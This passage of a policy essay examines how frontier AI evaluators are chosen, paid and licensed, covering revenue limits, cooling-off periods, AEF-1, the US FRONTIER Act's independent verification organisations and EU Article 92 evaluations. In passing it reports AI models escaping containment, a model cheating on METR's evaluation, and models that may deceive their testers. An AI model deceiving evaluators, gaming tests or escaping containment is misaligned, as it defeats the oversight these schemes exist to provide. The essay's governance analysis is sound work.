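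The limit can also penalize an evaluator for showing independence. Suppose the evaluator with five clients has found the extra $3.3 million and just meets the 15% limit. It then publishes a critical report, and the developer concerned switches to another evaluator. Total revenue falls by $2 million to $11.3 million, and each of the four remaining clients now provides almost 18%, which breaks the rule. A workable rule would need to average revenue over several years or allow time to replace a lost client. It would also need an exception for new evaluators, whose first client may provide all their income.

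An evaluator that meets the limit may still depend on the industry as a whole, because five developers at 15% each supply 75% of its revenue. Although these developers compete, none wants an evaluator known for finding fault with safeguards. The limit weakens one developer's threat to leave but does little to reduce the evaluator's need to stay acceptable to all of them.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, and note that an evaluator could meet a given limit more easily by also serving other AI companies or doing other kinds of work. A 25% limit would let an evaluator get all its revenue from four equal clients, but it would mainly prevent heavy reliance on any one of them. Lower limits favour large accounting firms, for which $2 million from a developer might be a fraction of 1% of revenue. Such a firm depends less on the client, but the bonus or promotion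 of the partner who runs its AI practice may still depend on keeping that client.

### Job moves and advisory work

Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a developer and an organisation that audits it. The wait makes former developer staff less likely to evaluate their own recent work or that of close colleagues. It also makes a future job at the developer less useful as a reward for an evaluator's lenient report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets, because evaluators who work in a developer's offices may learn things valuable to a competitor.

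A long wait is a problem in such a small field because the people who best understand a developer's monitoring system are often those who recently helped to build one, and their knowledge may soon be out of date. Where a long period would exclude too many of them, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. They accept that this person might then lead in name only, with a subcontractor doing all the real work. They suggest having lead auditors sign their findings, which has been shown to improve results in financial auditing. Illinois requires them to do so.

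Cooling-off periods do not end friendships or shared assumptions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that evaluators and frontier company staff often belong to the same professional and social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways. An evaluator who has never worked for a developer may therefore overlook the same things as its staff. Recruiting people from other fields would probably help more than making former employees wait another year, but those recruits would need time to learn the technical work.

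Banning evaluators from consulting for developers they audit removes two conflicts of interest. An evaluator that advised a developer on its safeguards would be checking its own advice. And if consulting paid better than auditing, the evaluator might go easy on the audit to protect the larger contract. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, bars auditors from selling many consulting services to public companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting in AI too.

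The boundary is harder to draw in AI because finding a fault and helping to fix it are often part of the same job. An evaluator that breaks through a monitoring system will usually explain how, and the Illinois Act calls for recommendations in the audit report where a developer has fallen short. A ban could allow recommendations in the report but not a separate contract to carry them out. The evaluator could still sell advice to companies it does not audit, which would also help it stay under a revenue limit. Even with the ban, the developer would still pay the audit fee, and the evaluator would still want to earn it again.

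### Disclosure and the AEF-1 standard

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and helps only if readers take the conflict into account or if the prospect of publishing it deters people from having one. Still, disclosure is the least burdensome of these rules, and evaluation reports have said so little about how evaluators are chosen and paid that even a few required sentences would be an improvement. Brundage and colleagues would go further and create public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

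Illinois requires less disclosure than readers need. The audit report doesn't have to include the size of the fee, whether the developer approached other auditors first, or any other work the auditor does for the developer, unless that work counts as a conflict. The developer also redacts and publishes the report itself. It may remove only what is necessary to protect things such as trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as that protection allows.

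The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has written a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that covers more of the relationship between evaluators and developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, it rules out payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's conditions for the work itself. Evaluators need at least the ability to put open-ended queries to a model, enough computing power and time to test it thoroughly, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

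The biosecurity evaluator SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard. It asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and does other assessments without payment, and it states in every public report which arrangement applied. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to hide poor results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

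This is stronger protection than METR had in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, where OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions. But AEF-1 binds the evaluators that adopt it, and a developer can refuse to sign a contract that follows it. The evaluator must then accept weaker terms or turn down the work, and the developer can look for a less demanding evaluator. The Forum recommends using its standards as a baseline for contracts. If most evaluators insisted on them, developers would find it harder to find a less demanding one.

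AEF-1 also judges one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues add a longer-term test of whether an evaluator can choose what to examine, publish freely and keep working across model releases without risking its access. They applied this test to twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams which designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition, which counts reliance on such resources as a limit on independence. Still, a rule about fees would miss this kind of dependence, such as METR's use of free tokens from developers.

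METR's experience shows that evaluators can hold back information even when they are not paid. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said it had tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what future assessments should disclose. Leaving out comparisons may have been a reasonable concession to get four competitors to take part, but customers and regulators would find them useful, and limits on fees or shareholdings would not restore them.

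### The European code and its exceptions

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models for the most serious risks, alongside the companies' own tests. Illinois instead requires an audit of compliance.

The code lets a company skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, another model that has already been through the code's risk assessment. This spares evaluators from repeating work on minor updates, but the company makes the initial comparison itself. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

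The code's exception for a failed search makes strict independence rules riskier. A 10% revenue limit or a ban on anyone with a developer's shares would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. If the code adopted such rules, more companies might honestly report that they could find nobody eligible, and their models would go without external evaluation. The Illinois Act makes no exception for a shortage of auditors, so if few qualify by 2028, developers will have a reason to press for a loose reading of "competence" or "financial interest".

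## Government licensing and accreditation of evaluators

The Illinois Act requires auditors to be competent but lets the developer decide who is. A licensing law would give that decision to the government. Evaluators would apply to a public body and show that they met certain conditions, and developers could use only licensed evaluators for the work the law requires. Accreditation is a similar official approval, though a law may let developers hire evaluators who lack it.

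A licence determines which organisations may evaluate models, but usually not which of them evaluates a particular developer or who pays. If five organisations hold licences, a developer can choose any of them, negotiate a fee and later switch to another, so the evaluator still has a reason to keep its client happy. Licensing also lets the government put an evaluator out of business by revoking its licence. The case for licensing therefore depends on whether evaluators fear that more than losing a client.

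### From regulatory markets to IVOs

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces the idea to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set objectives, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways to meet them. Companies would have to buy these regulators' services, so even the original design had developers paying.

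Fathom, a non-profit that says it takes no corporate donations, has spent two years developing a version of this idea and promoting it to lawmakers. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) check whether AI systems meet them. An IVO would test models with its own methods, whereas the Illinois auditor mainly checks that a company does what it promised. In the basic model, AI companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and clearer legal standing.

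Fathom now thinks participation should be mandatory for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, but would keep it voluntary for lesser harms to people and property. It also writes that a competitive market fits the voluntary part "more naturally than the mandatory one", and leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many. This is a notable concession from the IVO model's main promoter, because the leading federal bill would require developers to use an IVO and have IVOs compete for their business.

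### Two kinds of outside check

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House in July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and sets two size thresholds for their developers, measured over the previous three years and including affiliates.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
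|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | more than $50 million | more than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | at least $1 billion | at least $10 billion |
| Outside check | yearly audit of compliance with its own safety framework | the same audit, plus ongoing assessment of whether its framework and safeguards are adequate |
| Who may do it | any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | for the assessment, only a licensed IVO |

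The IVO requirement applies only to developers that pass both the revenue and the spending threshold. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earns anything and still be exempt. He would apply the requirement to developers that pass either threshold. The bill lets the government raise the thresholds but not lower them.

The yearly auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, even if the framework is weak, while the IVO assesses whether the framework and the company's governance, risk monitoring and risk reduction achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of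 more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The IVO's assessment also covers models that the company uses only internally.

The IVO requirement would start a year after the government first licenses an IVO that has capacity to take on a client, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as very large, whichever is later. If nobody obtains a licence, no developer has to hire an IVO. This avoids the Illinois problem of requiring an audit that too few people may be able to perform, but slow or overly strict licensing would delay the requirement for every developer.

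### Getting a licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan that sets out:

- the tests, measurements and methods it would use, and how it would keep them up to date
- how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer made them
- the qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". Expert panels could advise on these decisions.

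The bill tells the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and the disclosure of funding within 180 days of enactment, but it does not define independence from the industry. IVOs would have to report their sources of funding and revenue to the government and audit their own staff and leadership for ties to the industry. Depending on how the Under Secretary writes the rules, they could exclude METR for its free use of developers' models, Apollo Research for its fees and Epoch AI for its AI stocks, or they could admit any applicant with a written policy on conflicts.

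Fees from developers presumably could not by themselves disqualify an applicant, since the bill requires developers to "retain" IVOs and provides no other funding for them. But an IVO that earned all its income from very large developers would look independent of the industry only in a fairly narrow sense.

### Selection and payment under the bill

King says that each very large developer would retain a licensed IVO "of its choice". That phrase is not in the bill, but it is the natural reading of a duty to retain an IVO. The bill sets no minimum contract length, does not require developers to rotate IVOs, and does not limit switching.

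For the yearly compliance audit, the bill has the same basic payment terms as Illinois, including the bans on fees that depend on results and on financial interests between the two parties. The section on IVOs has no payment terms, so it doesn't specify who pays, cap the fee or repeat the ban on fees that depend on results. Although the IVO check has more at stake than the audit, the bill gives it fewer financial protections.

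The Under Secretary could fill much of this gap in the conflict-of-interest rules. The rules could ban fees that depend on results, stop IVOs from selling advice to the developers they assess, or limit how much of an IVO's revenue comes from one client. A revenue limit would be hard to set because so few companies would meet the higher threshold. Rules that took the choice of IVO away from developers would have a weaker legal basis, since the bill makes developers responsible for retaining one.

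### From assessment to government report

Under this bill, an IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The government would receive the findings without the developer's approval, whereas METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary. The IVO's lead official would sign each report and certify that it omits nothing material and that the IVO has no conflicts of interest as the rules define them.

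The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to act on any recommendations, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether that was enough. By day 30, the developer would have to send the government a response that includes the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Officials could challenge redactions they thought too broad. If an IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report that within a week.

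Simultaneous reporting limits a developer's power to suppress a finished report, but it does less to prevent the developer from pressuring the IVO during drafting. The IVO section does not stop the developer and the IVO from discussing drafts, so the developer can express displeasure months before the report is due. The Under Secretary could at least compare the report with the evidence, because developers and IVOs would have to keep unredacted reports and supporting material for five years and provide them on request.

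A developer that failed to retain an IVO or obstructed one would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A year without an IVO could cost up to $365 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. However, the IVO section does not require the developer to follow the IVO's recommendations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and IVOs would have to refer such cases within 72 hours.

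Fathom welcomes the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps earlier. In Gujarat, more accurate audits reduced pollution because the regulator already punished the worst polluters, so Fathom is probably right that reports alone would achieve less. But stronger powers would make a harsh report more damaging to the developer, giving it more reason to want a lenient IVO.

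### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding any of the following:

- The plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- A material change compromised its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified did not achieve acceptable risk mitigation.
- Changes in technology made its methods obsolete.
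- It broke its obligations under the section on IVOs.

Under an exception to the fourth ground, an IVO keeps its licence if it identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and can show that the developer's failure to act was to blame. This rewards IVOs for documenting problems, but it could also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

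Revocation matters more because the bill removes most of the threat of lawsuits. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the applicable rules could not count as having committed wilful misconduct. If a model it had approved caused $10 billion in damage to computer systems but hurt nobody, the victims could not sue the IVO.

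Some immunity may be justified, because a single catastrophe could cost far more than any evaluator owns, and few would enter the market if one mistake could ruin them. But the immunity covers careless work as well as honest mistakes, and the section's fines apply only to developers. The only penalty the bill itself sets for a negligent IVO is revocation of its licence, though the rules could require the IVO to correct poor work first.

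The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to report every year on the IVO market. The GAO would count the licensed IVOs, assess their capacity, examine threats to their independence from the industry and recommend changes. Its first report would be due within a year of enactment, probably before most IVOs had assessed anyone. If the GAO also compared the IVOs' findings, later reports could show whether developers were mostly hiring a few lenient IVOs.

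### The earlier draft and the bill's prospects

The licensing plan first appeared in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have had the director of CAISI license the IVOs and required large developers to retain them. The July bill moved licensing to the new Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office in only one line of its definitions.

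King reports that more than 200 state legislators opposed the draft's limits on state AI laws. The July bill's limits are narrower but still cover third-party auditing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits and verification of catastrophic risk, and names the Illinois, California and New York laws as examples of what the bill targets.

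LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and lists no further action by September. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### State schemes

States have mostly tried voluntary schemes. California's SB 813, which failed, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers. The version its sponsor proposed in 2025 would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. The FRONTIER Act instead gives legal protection to the independent verification organization (IVO).

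Legal protection would give developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but it could also give them more reason to look for a lenient evaluator. A developer that wants certification to win customers' trust needs an evaluator those customers respect, but one that mainly wants protection in court can use any approved evaluator and has an incentive to choose the one that is easiest to satisfy.

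Virginia ordered a study of the IVO model in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary IVO pilot the next month. Fathom says that in Connecticut's pilot the state sets safety outcomes, independent experts check whether products meet them, and participating companies earn a signal they can show the market. The pilot could show whether IVOs can turn a state's broad outcomes into workable tests. It will provide less evidence about reluctant developers, because the companies that volunteer will probably be those that expect to do well.

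A proposal in New York would create a role for accredited assessors under the RAISE Act. RAISE doesn't require an outside audit, so accreditation would change little unless developers also had to use an accredited assessor or gained something by doing so. Accreditation would still help a developer that wanted an outside assessment but could not tell which evaluators were competent.

### One client or the whole business

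King argues that IVOs would have strong reasons to do good work. Each would build a track record, and developers would avoid any IVO known for being slow or incompetent. Above all, an IVO would have to deliver rigorous results or lose its licence.

The first part of this argument shows that competition would favour fast and technically skilled IVOs, but not that it would favour strict ones, because a lenient IVO can be both. The argument therefore depends mainly on revocation.

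Losing a licence is worse than losing a client, but it may also be much less likely. Suppose an IVO has five clients who each pay it the same amount, and an honest but harsh report on one of them would create a 50% chance of losing that client. Softening the report avoids an expected loss of half a contract, but the IVO loses all five contracts if the government finds out and revokes its licence. On average, the IVO loses more than it gains by softening the report if the chance of revocation is above 10%.

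| Situation | Expected loss from honest reports | Loss if the licence goes | Chance of revocation needed to deter leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five clients, one report to soften | half a contract | five contracts | above 10% |
| Five clients, five reports to soften | two and a half contracts | five contracts | above 50% |
| One client, one report to soften | half a contract | one contract | above 50% |

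The threat of losing its licence works best at deterring an IVO with many clients from doing one of them an occasional favour. It works less well on an IVO with only one client, because losing the client would ruin it just as losing the licence would. It is also weaker against an IVO that is lenient with every client, although five softened reports would be easier to catch than one. The numbers in this example are invented, and they leave out professional pride and the new clients that a reputation for leniency might attract, but they show that deterrence depends on more than the size of the penalty.

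It also matters whether the government could tell that an IVO had been lenient. Catastrophes are rare, so an IVO could approve weak safeguards for years before one failed. The bill's standard also leaves room for honest disagreement. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $40 billion and the worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of that accident at 2% expects $20 billion in harm and finds the risk acceptable, while one that puts it at 5% expects $50 billion in harm and finds the risk unacceptable. If the evidence doesn't show which estimate is right, the Under Secretary would struggle to prove that the first IVO deserved to lose its licence.

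In Gujarat, the threat of being struck off did not keep auditors honest, and their reports became much more accurate only under a package of changes that included unannounced re-checks. The FRONTIER Act would allow something similar by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. But the bill doesn't require a minimum number of re-checks, say who would choose the second assessor, or require that assessor to be a different IVO. Routine re-checks by a different assessor would make the threat of revocation more believable than adding further grounds for revocation would.

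Even with good evidence, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence. If only three IVOs existed and one lost its licence, the developers using it would need one of the other two to take them on. The bill gives those developers no grace period, so they could face daily fines through no fault of their own. That risk gives developers some reason to avoid an IVO that looks likely to lose its licence, which helps the supporters' case, but it also gives them a reason to lobby against revocation.

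The threat of revocation could also make IVOs too eager to please the government. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the Commerce Department also promotes American business. An IVO might be lenient with a developer it expected the department to favour, or harsh with one it expected the department to oppose. The expert panels would reduce this risk only if the Under Secretary listened to them.

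### Shopping for the most lenient licence-holder

A licence sets a minimum standard, but developers could still look for whichever IVO came closest to that minimum. Without asking for leniency, they could read the published reports, see which IVO found the fewest problems and hire it next time. Stricter IVOs would then have to relax their methods or lose clients.

Fathom reports that Anthropic's policy framework, published in June 2026, calls for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. OpenAI's proposal from around the same time would let developers hire their own auditors, who would not need a government licence. Fathom considers it the weakest of the main proposals at separating the company from its tester. Leading developers therefore disagree about whether licensing is necessary, and Anthropic, which favours it, thinks it needs further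 protection against shopping.

A high minimum standard would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient IVO. The Under Secretary could publish required tests and specify how IVOs must treat uncertain results, such as whether to count a model's cheating as a failure, a choice that greatly affected METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. But detailed rules would give up some of the flexibility that regulatory markets are supposed to provide and could become outdated quickly.

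A simpler option would be to require developers to explain why they changed IVOs. US public companies must already disclose when they change their financial auditor and whether they had disagreements beforehand. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would name its IVO in its response to the government, so the Under Secretary would see a switch but not automatically learn the reason. Requiring the developer to report the reason, and the former IVO to give a separate statement, would expose the clearest cases of developers replacing an IVO for being too strict. It would not catch a developer that chose a lenient IVO at the start and kept it.

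Another proposal would create an oversight body for AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the PCAOB to oversee the firms that audit US public companies. The board registers these firms, sets auditing standards, inspects samples of past audits and can fine or bar firms and individual auditors. It inspects the firms with the most public clients every year and others at least once every three years.

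An AI version could examine an IVO's files without waiting for a catastrophe, and check whether the IVO ignored evidence or dropped a test that went badly. It could also fine an IVO or bar one evaluator, so it wouldn't have to choose between ending a whole business and doing nothing. The records that the FRONTIER Act requires IVOs to keep would give inspectors much of the material they need. But the inspectors would have to understand the work as well as the IVOs do, and they would come from the same small group of experts that IVOs recruit from.

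Companies still choose and pay the auditors that the PCAOB oversees. At listed companies, Sarbanes–Oxley moved the choice from managers to a committee of independent directors. A licensing law could require the same of AI developers, so that executives could not dismiss the IVO that examines their safety decisions. The directors would still owe their duties to the developer.

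## Assignment of evaluators by a third party

Under third-party assignment, someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a fund, chooses the evaluator, and the developer has to accept the choice. This differs from selection by independent directors, who may choose an auditor more carefully than executives would but still choose on the developer's behalf. It also differs from licensing, which doesn't determine who evaluates a particular developer.

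The party that chooses an evaluator doesn't have to be the one that pays it. A regulator could choose an evaluator and have it bill the developer, or a developer could choose an evaluator paid from a common fund.

| | Developer pays | Someone else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer selects | An audit under the Illinois Act | METR's donor-funded evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Third party selects | A regulator names the evaluator, which bills the developer | The audits under Gujarat's new system |

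A developer that pays an assigned evaluator can dispute its invoices, but it can't reward a lenient report with another contract. The regulator would have to set the fee, since the evaluator could otherwise overcharge a client that cannot leave. If a fund pays the evaluator but the developer chooses it, the evaluator still depends on the developer for its next contract. If a law could change only who chooses the evaluator or only who pays it, changing who chooses would probably be better, though nobody has tested the two separately for AI.

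### Methods of assignment

In a lottery, an administrator lists the qualified evaluators, removes those with conflicts of interest and draws a name at random. If the draw is honest, anyone who wants to influence the match has to influence the list. An official could keep a strict evaluator off it, or a developer could lobby for security requirements that only its preferred evaluators meet. Evaluators also have some influence if they can turn down jobs, because a developer known for being difficult may end up with an evaluator that is short of work.

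If a regulator or government institute appoints the evaluator, it can choose one with the right skills. This method also gives officials the most influence over who evaluates which developer, and developers can lobby those officials. Developers also supply much of the information about which risks need testing, and this affects which specialist looks suitable.

Rotation replaces a developer's evaluator after a fixed term, but someone still has to choose the successor. Gujarat's old system had a rotation rule, but the plants chose the replacement auditors and the false readings continued. If the regulator fixes the order of evaluators years in advance, the developer knows who the next ones are and has time to court them with advisory work or job offers. Choosing each successor shortly before the handover would leave less time for this.

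A rotation rule can apply to organisations or to individuals. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop mentions rotating individual evaluators as a possible safeguard when they work inside a developer for long periods. Similarly, in the United States, the lead partner on a public company's financial audit must leave it after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm. Rotating individuals breaks up friendships with the client's staff and preserves the organisation's knowledge of the client, but the organisation still has an incentive to keep the client.

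With a shortlist, the third party offers several names and the developer may reject some of them. If the list has two names and the developer can reject one without giving a reason, the developer is choosing its evaluator. A longer list does not fully solve this. With five names and one rejection, the developer can still exclude the strictest evaluator, which gives evaluators who understand this a reason to be less strict.

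A right to object to an assigned evaluator is useful because the developer may know about a conflict of interest that the regulator missed. Requiring proof of the conflict would keep this benefit without letting the developer veto evaluators at will.

### Three developers and six evaluators

Suppose developers A, B and C each need one evaluator. The main worry about A's new model is biological weapons. For B's it is hacking, and for C's it is that the model may deceive its testers. Six evaluators hold licences, two specialising in each of these risks.

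| Evaluator | Conflict of interest | Developers it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Biology 1 | None | A, B, C |
| Biology 2 | Advised A last year | B, C |
| Cyber 1 | Sells security services to B | A, C |
| Cyber 2 | Its lead evaluator owns shares in A | B, C |
| Deception 1 | Its founders recently left C | A, B |
| Deception 2 | Advises both B and C | A |

After the exclusions, each developer still has four eligible evaluators, but only one of A's is a biology specialist, only one of B's is a cyber specialist, and none of C's is a deception specialist.

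A lottery that ignored specialism would usually give at least one developer the wrong evaluator. If the administrator drew separately for each developer and allowed an evaluator to take more than one job, A would have a one in four chance of getting a biology specialist, and B the same chance of getting a cyber specialist. Both would get the right one only one time in 16. A might instead get Deception 2, which could report no serious problems because it didn't know which biological questions to ask. That report would be worth very little, even though it was independent of A.

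Limiting the draw to evaluators with the right specialism leaves one candidate for A, one for B and none for C, so the choice is no longer random. A can therefore predict that Biology 1 will be its evaluator and offer it a small advisory contract. If Biology 1 accepts, the conflict of interest disqualifies the only independent biology specialist. The regulator could prevent this by banning listed evaluators from doing any other work for developers, but some of them would lose much of their income.

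A regulator that appointed evaluators directly could send Biology 1 to A and Cyber 2 to B. For C it would have to compromise, perhaps by putting Cyber 1 in charge and letting a specialist from Deception 1 do a narrow technical job, much as Brundage and colleagues suggest for people who recently worked at a developer. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, but the specialists would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO. C could therefore get a deception specialist only if the Under Secretary wrote rules that allowed some conflicts.

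If conflicts of interest typically ruled out half the specialists, each field would need about four evaluators to leave two for the lottery, or 12 in this example instead of six. Until there are that many, a sensible rule might be to hold a lottery when at least two suitable evaluators remain, and otherwise to appoint one and publish the reasons.

### Appointment under the EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has a legal power to choose evaluators. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, may evaluate a model for either of two reasons:

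- to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after the Act's scientific panel has issued a formal alert.

The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may then appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. The Commission doesn't need the developer's consent and can fine a developer that refuses access.

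The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to choose these experts through a public call for applicants, by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, or through public procurement. The Commission may also use the call to create a standing list from which it can later pick experts without another competition. The regulation does not provide for a lottery or set a rotation period. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

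When the European Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the developer under examination, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission doesn't have to reject an expert for having such a contract, so an evaluator like Apollo Research, which sells its services to developers, might still qualify.

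Developers can object to an expert by submitting evidence that the expert fails the legal criteria. The Commission may end the appointment if the evidence proves this "manifestly and unequivocally", which is a demanding standard. Developers cannot use this process to remove an expert merely for being strict.

Eligibility rules narrowed the field of candidates for the scientific panel. The European Commission sought 60 members with a PhD or equivalent experience who were independent of any AI provider. It required 80% of them to come from the EU or the four countries of the European Free Trade Association. That left at most 12 seats for people from all other countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, where METR and Apollo Research are based. Members serve in a personal capacity, so appointing one does not bring in an evaluation team. The Commission's rules provide for paying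 members for tasks they carry out at the AI Office's request.

The Commission has also hired specialist organisations. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for technical help with monitoring compliance, including work under Article 92. Five of its six parts cover specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the research group FAR.AI leads the team that won the CBRN part. The team, which also includes SecureBio, will assess frontier models, develop benchmarks and model possible threats.

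Hiring one team per risk solves the problem of matching specialists to models, but it leaves no obvious substitute if that team has a conflict of interest. If a company had paid SecureBio's costs, the Commission would have to weigh that relationship before asking the consortium to carry out an Article 92 evaluation of the company.

### Use of the power so far

The AI Office seems to have used its milder powers first. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel contributed questions to those requests, but mentions no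 Article 92 evaluation.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November open letter that urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with stronger measures, starting with evaluations. This suggests that the Commission had not yet done any. Requesting information first makes legal sense, because one ground for an evaluation is that the information gathered is insufficient. Staffing may also matter. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the evaluation unit in July.

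Developers still choose the evaluators for most work under the EU rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that sign the code must give independent evaluators free access to their models for monitoring after release, but the companies publish their own criteria for selecting them.

The AI Office wants more control over who qualifies as an evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a planned system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from developers, including financial independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed it at a workshop in July 2026. According to the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the workshop concerned evaluators hired by developers and did not cover the requirements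 for experts the Commission appoints. The scores could still be useful for assignment later, since a regulator running a lottery would need a way to decide which evaluators to include.

### Extra assessments under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, check that the developer had made recommended corrections, or monitor a significant change in risk, for example after a safety incident. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives allows two kinds of order.

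The first requires the developer to "obtain" an assessment. The bill defines an assessment as a review by a licensed IVO, so the developer would have to use one, but it could presumably choose which. It might ask its usual IVO, which would then be checking its own work.

The second requires "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report. This could mean any licensed IVO, including one the developer had never hired. The bill's access rule supports this reading, because it requires developers to open their records and systems to "an IVO", without limiting this to the one they retained. On this reading, the government could choose the assessor.

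A developer could reply that the rest of the section concerns the IVO it retains, so the government can demand an extra report only from that IVO. It could add that the bill doesn't specify who would pay an IVO the developer had not hired. The Under Secretary might be able to settle both questions through the general power to make rules for IVOs, but Congress could settle them more securely by adding a sentence that lets the Under Secretary name a different IVO and set a reasonable fee for the developer to pay.

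Article 92 clearly lets the Commission choose the evaluator but limits the reasons for an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act gives the government more flexibility about when to order an evaluation but is much less clear about who chooses the evaluator. Under both, the developer would keep choosing its regular evaluators, and government selection would be an occasional check on them.

Occasional checks could still do a lot of good if evaluators expected them. If five very large developers each received two IVO reports a year, the Under Secretary could match Gujarat's 20% re-check rate by having two of those ten assessments repeated by IVOs the developers had not chosen. That would need far fewer spare evaluators than assigning all the regular work.

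### Losing knowledge of a developer's systems

A newly assigned evaluator has to learn the developer's systems and the weak points of its earlier models. It learns some of this from the developer, which can steer it away from problems. These drawbacks are greatest for embedded evaluation, which the European Commission describes as giving outside evaluators employee-like access over an extended period.

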